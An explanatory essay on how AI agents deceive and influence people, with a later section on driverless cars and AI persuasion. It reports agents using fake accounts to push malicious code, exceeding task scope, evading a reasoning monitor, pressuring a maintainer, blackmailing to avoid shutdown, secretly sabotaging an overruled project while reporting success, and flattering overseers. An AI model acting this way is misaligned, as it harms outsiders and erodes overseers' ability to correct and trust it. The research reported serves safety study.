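Anthropic also found that its automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and in this case the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An agent that has convinced itself that its plan is harmless has no reason to hide its thinking, unlike an AI that plots a treacherous turn, so it may get past a monitor without understanding what the monitor looks for.

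### Pressure on a matplotlib maintainer

Another agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. In February 2026, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

AISI's agent tried to change what people believed about its code, whereas this one tried to make refusing it unpleasant. That takes less insight into the individual, since nearly everyone dislikes public criticism. The agent also seems to have known that it was dealing with a real person whose reputation could suffer, since its tactic makes no sense otherwise. The case is weaker evidence of what models do unprompted, because the agent was set up by a private user whose instructions may have encouraged it to be combative.

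### The same behaviour in simulations

A single incident can't show how often models behave like this, so AISI wrote 100 scenarios resembling its own exercise and ran them in a simulated world where other language models played the internet and the people on it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in September.

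GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code into an outsider's project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some of its social tactics went further than those in the real incident. It sometimes made harmless contributions before the malicious one, and it used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

In the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs. Each time, it got the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. As with Mythos 5, an explicit rule greatly reduced attacks. When the instructions added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the full attack occurred in four of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

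Järviniemi and colleagues later extended the comparison to eight models. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempt (%) | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
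| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it ought not to attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack.

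### Whether models know that they are in a test

Models in such tests may detect that nobody is getting hurt. In the October comparison, Astra's output in 89% of runs correctly described the responses it was receiving as fabricated. If that is why it attacked, the tests exaggerate what it would do to real people.

Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of Astra's behaviour, but they give reasons not to dismiss the results. Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets it had called probably real. It also found evidence of fakery that wasn't there. For example, it declared a string fake for being 63 characters long, when the string had the correct 64. Astra was also breaking the rules of its task, whatever it believed about the targets.

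The July incident weakens the objection further, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its victims were imaginary when they were real people. OpenAI has also found that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. A model's statement that its victims are imaginary is therefore poor evidence that it would spare real ones.

A model can also look safer than it is if it suspects that researchers are testing its behaviour rather than its hacking skills, because it then has a reason to behave well. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which almost never attacked, raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic credits better training,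 and has some evidence that adding safety exercises to training reduces biased reasoning. AISI says it can't separate such an improvement from a greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations could be true, but awareness of being tested wouldn't protect people outside a test.

### From blackmail to quiet sabotage

People had the same dispute over an earlier experiment. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models handled a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and leading models from other companies did so nearly as often. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down.

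Critics said the set-up was so contrived that models would recognise it as a test. The researchers had partly checked this by asking Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that recognising the test made the model behave better, so the experiment may have understated the danger. But the two groups of runs could have differed in other ways, and a model's stated view of its situation does not always drive its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against blackmail in the original tests.

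Their own 2026 experiments include a subtler deception that relied more on predicting what overseers would do. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project that it objected to. The project leader, Maya, overruled the objection and restricted where the agent could post. The agent reasoned that if it cancelled the planned training run, Maya and her colleagues would notice and start it again. It therefore left the run in place, secretly made the disputed step ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when Maya asked direct questions, which it said "left me no room to lie by omission".

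The agent had considered what its overseers would notice and how they would respond, and had chosen its action accordingly. A treacherous turn would require the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in 1 of 20 runs, although most of the eleven sometimes intervened and told the team.

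In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so there is no clear sign that suspicion made a difference. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would make certain models, including this one, misbehave, so the figures show that the behaviour recurs but don't measure how common it is in ordinary work.

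### How much danger these agents posed

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling what Mythos 5 did to the maintainers "a severe form of dishonesty". But the agent was trying to finish an assigned exercise, and there is no sign that it wanted power for any other purpose. Anthropic also saw no goals beyond the task in its other incidents. A takeover would require many successful deceptions, and this agent failed to deceive the maintainer it most needed.

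The fullest accounts of the incident come from UK AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model. The evaluation group METR is due to review the incident independently. UK AISI warned that no technical barrier in the test would reliably stop a more capable agent from doing the same.

AI agents' limited ability protects people less with each more capable model. When Mythos 5 left outsiders alone in AISI's simulations, it was usually because it lacked the ability to get past practical obstacles.

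## How well deployed systems read and influence people

The agents in these incidents received information about people only as text. A driverless car has to detect people in the street and predict where they will go in the next few seconds. Mistakes can injure people, so accident records show how well the car does this.

### A pedestrian the software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that she was crossing outside a crosswalk and that the software's design did not account for pedestrians who did so.

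The car's sensors detected Herzberg nearly six seconds before the impact. But the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it could not predict her path while its classification kept changing. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Police concluded that the human operator had been watching a television show.

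The car detected Herzberg in good time, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian and could not predict that she would walk across the road. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." In the kitchen example, this is like giving one of the woman's possible aims a prior of zero, which no evidence could then raise. Uber's software may not have used Bayes' rule, but leaving out a possibility has the same effect.

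### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a far better record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares how many crashes they have with how many it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes in which someone was injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
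|---|---|---|
| All | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77, according to the company's own analysis. The human rate is adjusted for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports a smaller difference from an independent study, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles.

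It is hard to tell how much of this safety comes from predicting people. A car with sensors facing every direction and no drunk driver would hit fewer pedestrians even if it treated them only as moving obstacles. Predicting where someone will be in three seconds also requires much less insight than predicting what they will do next week. Still, the cars could hardly have achieved this record if their software regularly misjudged where pedestrians were going.

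### The car that tried to pass the police

Waymo's comparison leaves freeways out of the human figures, and its cars had trouble on freeways in November 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two episodes. On 5 November, three cars drove into a stretch of Route 101 that was closed for construction. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

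Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused them in May over the same kind of problem, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times before.

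A driver who has never heard of a traffic break can usually work out that the officers don't want anyone to pass. Waymo's car behaved as though the patrol cars were slow traffic to overtake. It presumably detected the vehicles ahead, since it did not hit anyone. It may not have recognised them as police, or it may have recognised them without working out what the officers wanted. The second explanation would fit Dreyfus's argument about unwritten shared practices.

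Detecting people and understanding their intentions are therefore separate abilities, and machines are much better at the first. This is worrying if the danger is an AI with weapons, because such an AI needs to find people more than it needs to understand them. However, the cars' safety record comes from people who want to be seen, so it is weak evidence of how well a machine would find people who were hiding from it.

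### Looking for persuasion outside the laboratory

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that by 2026 models could out-persuade champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Any political campaign or intelligence agency can use such models, so their effects should be visible somewhere.

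In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI-generated advertisements had changed voters' minds and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements for that month's US midterm elections, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

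Foreign propaganda seems to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

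This evidence is suggestive, but it mostly concerns advertisements and social media posts, which are one-way messages, whereas the largest effects in trials came from conversations. The election result is also a poor test because there was no control group. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans one point while other events lost them five, the polls would have missed by the same four points.

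Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters are a closer match to the trials. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who did, 10–20% kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more.

### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers pay trial participants for their attention, but a canvasser has to get it before the person closes the door.

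The low reply rate could hide even a very strong effect. Suppose that everyone who answered the campaign's chatbot shifted by 13 points, about as much as people did in the trials. Averaged over all the voters whom the campaign targeted, the shift would be

0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points,

which no ordinary poll could detect. So the chatbots might be just as persuasive in an election as in a laboratory and still leave no visible mark.

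People may be especially unwilling to talk to a machine about politics. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so.

The need to get people's attention also limits how much money AI can save. Felix Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the expense is probably in getting people into the conversation. A more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost per persuaded voter only by persuading more of the people it reached.

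How much this protects people depends on how many of them the persuader needs. A candidate who needs half the electorate can do little with a reply rate of 1.7%. But an AI that wrote to 100,000 people would get 1,700 conversations at that rate, and it might need only a handful of helpers. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* similarly says that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, rather than the persuasiveness of any single message. However, writing to so many people would make it harder for the AI to keep its plans secret.

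### Other reasons the effects are hard to see

Tadepalli suggests that people in trials treat the AI as a reliable source by default, whereas voters and social media users are more suspicious. But people can be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. This result may not carry over to elections, because people may defend their views on abortion or taxes more vigorously than their views on exercise.

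In Hackenburg's trials, most of the change in opinion disappeared within months, so a conversation in spring might have little effect on a vote in November. Competition could also limit the effect on elections. If rival campaigns used equally good chatbots, each might persuade many people without changing the result. Such offsetting can't explain the midterms, where one party did nearly all the spending on AI advertisements, but it could hide the effects of AI in a more even contest.

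Businesses that make their money by persuading people would have reason to adopt a superhuman persuader quickly. Linch finds that these businesses use language models about as much as other office-based businesses do, and much less than software engineers do. This is some evidence that the models are less useful for selling than the trials suggest. However, much selling happens by phone or in person, or depends on relationships built over years, so a system that excelled at short text conversations might still do little to increase sales.

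Linch (October 2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that researchers know much less about how persuasive AI is than about how good it is at mathematics or hacking. Experiments tend to use outdated models, and ethical rules prevent researchers from testing the nastiest methods. Outside experiments, an effective influence operation may never be discovered. OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch.

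Despite these problems, Linch gives more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and so gives current systems a modest rating. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that success in trials does not translate into persuasion outside them. The evidence fits Linch's cautious estimate better because, although campaigns have not turned persuasive models into votes, the reply rates suggest that the models rarely got a chance to persuade anyone.

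### Signs of influence

In one field experiment, researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and were more successful at changing minds than 98% of real users. But contractors who rated GPT-4o's arguments in similar discussions for OpenAI placed the model only at about the 78th percentile.

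The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical, but thinks this makes it a more realistic guide to how an AI trying to seize power would behave, since it would also cheat. The study is evidence that AI can persuade people who aren't being paid by researchers to take part. But everyone who posted on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts never had to compete for attention.

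AISI lists reports from the past year of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, and of extremist groups that used it to recruit on a larger scale. It lists these alongside the July incident in its own testing, but notes that such cases don't show how effective AI is at influencing people. A fake worker who gets hired has fooled an employer, but a person directed the fraud, and the AI may only have saved time.

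Getting people's attention also seems to be less of a problem for a chatbot they already use, because they start the conversations themselves. The AI Security Institute warns that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and dangerous behaviour. These are much more serious acts than signing a petition.

### Flattery without a plan

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The model praised poor ideas, reinforced users' doubts and anger, and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released it even though some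 expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The flattery arose because training reinforced whatever people approved of, much as it did with the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and there is no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Linch counts this as a form of persuasion in which training gives a system habits that influence people without any strategy. It also requires little understanding of people, because most of them like being agreed with. A month later, *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) listed excessive flattery among the once academic worries that had turned up in real products.

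Deployed chatbots adapt to individuals to some extent. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, reports emerging evidence that language models behave differently depending on who they take the user to be. For example, they may refuse a dangerous request from one kind of person but grant it to another, or show prejudice against users of a particular dialect. This is a model of people in the minimal sense, and its effects can occur without anyone intending them.

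Flattery pushes people further in the direction they were already going, which limits its use for taking control if the AI needs them to go elsewhere. But a flattering tone can also help a model hold its position. MIT Sloan describes research in which professionals questioned a language model's conclusions. The model told them that their assessments were correct, copied their language and talked about what "we" should do, while it brought up further evidence for its original conclusion, some of it potentially weak. The researchers attribute this to training that made the model engaging. An overseer who checks an AI's work by questioning it could come away more confident in a wrong answer.

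The GPT-4o update was also easy to notice, because it flattered millions of people in public and they complained. A subtler bias might have stayed in place, so the absence of dramatic effects does not show that a system has no influence.

### What the record says about stronger systems

By late 2026, anyone with a modest budget could use models that win debates against experts, and no election result had visibly depended on them. If those models could reliably change the minds of people who were not already listening, somebody would probably have shown it by now. This record is strong evidence against the idea that current AI can persuade anyone of anything.

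The lack of effects today is much weaker evidence about future systems, because we would expect to see few effects now whether or not AI becomes a superhuman persuader in a few years. Driverless cars show that early failures can be a poor guide to later performance. In 2018, Uber's software could not handle a woman crossing the road in the wrong place. Eight years later, a different company's cars were injuring far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have.

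Waymo got clear feedback on its driving because collisions are easy to detect. An AI trying to persuade someone often never learns whether it changed the person's mind or only ended the conversation. Chatbots do get plenty of feedback on whether people like their answers, which may be why flattery appeared before more purposeful kinds of influence. An AI trying to learn how to recruit accomplices would have fewer chances to practise, and each failure might expose it.

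Future systems may also face fewer obstacles than present ones. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence a decision-maker's allies, constituents and social media as well as the decision-maker, and that avoiding AI might become impossible. AI systems would then have much less trouble getting attention, and competing messages would protect people less if AI systems wrote most of them.

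Politicians already depend on advisers who know more than they do, and democracies have survived it. Politicians can ask a second adviser and can often judge the results for themselves. Both safeguards would weaken if the advisers all relied on the same model and the questions became too difficult for people to follow.
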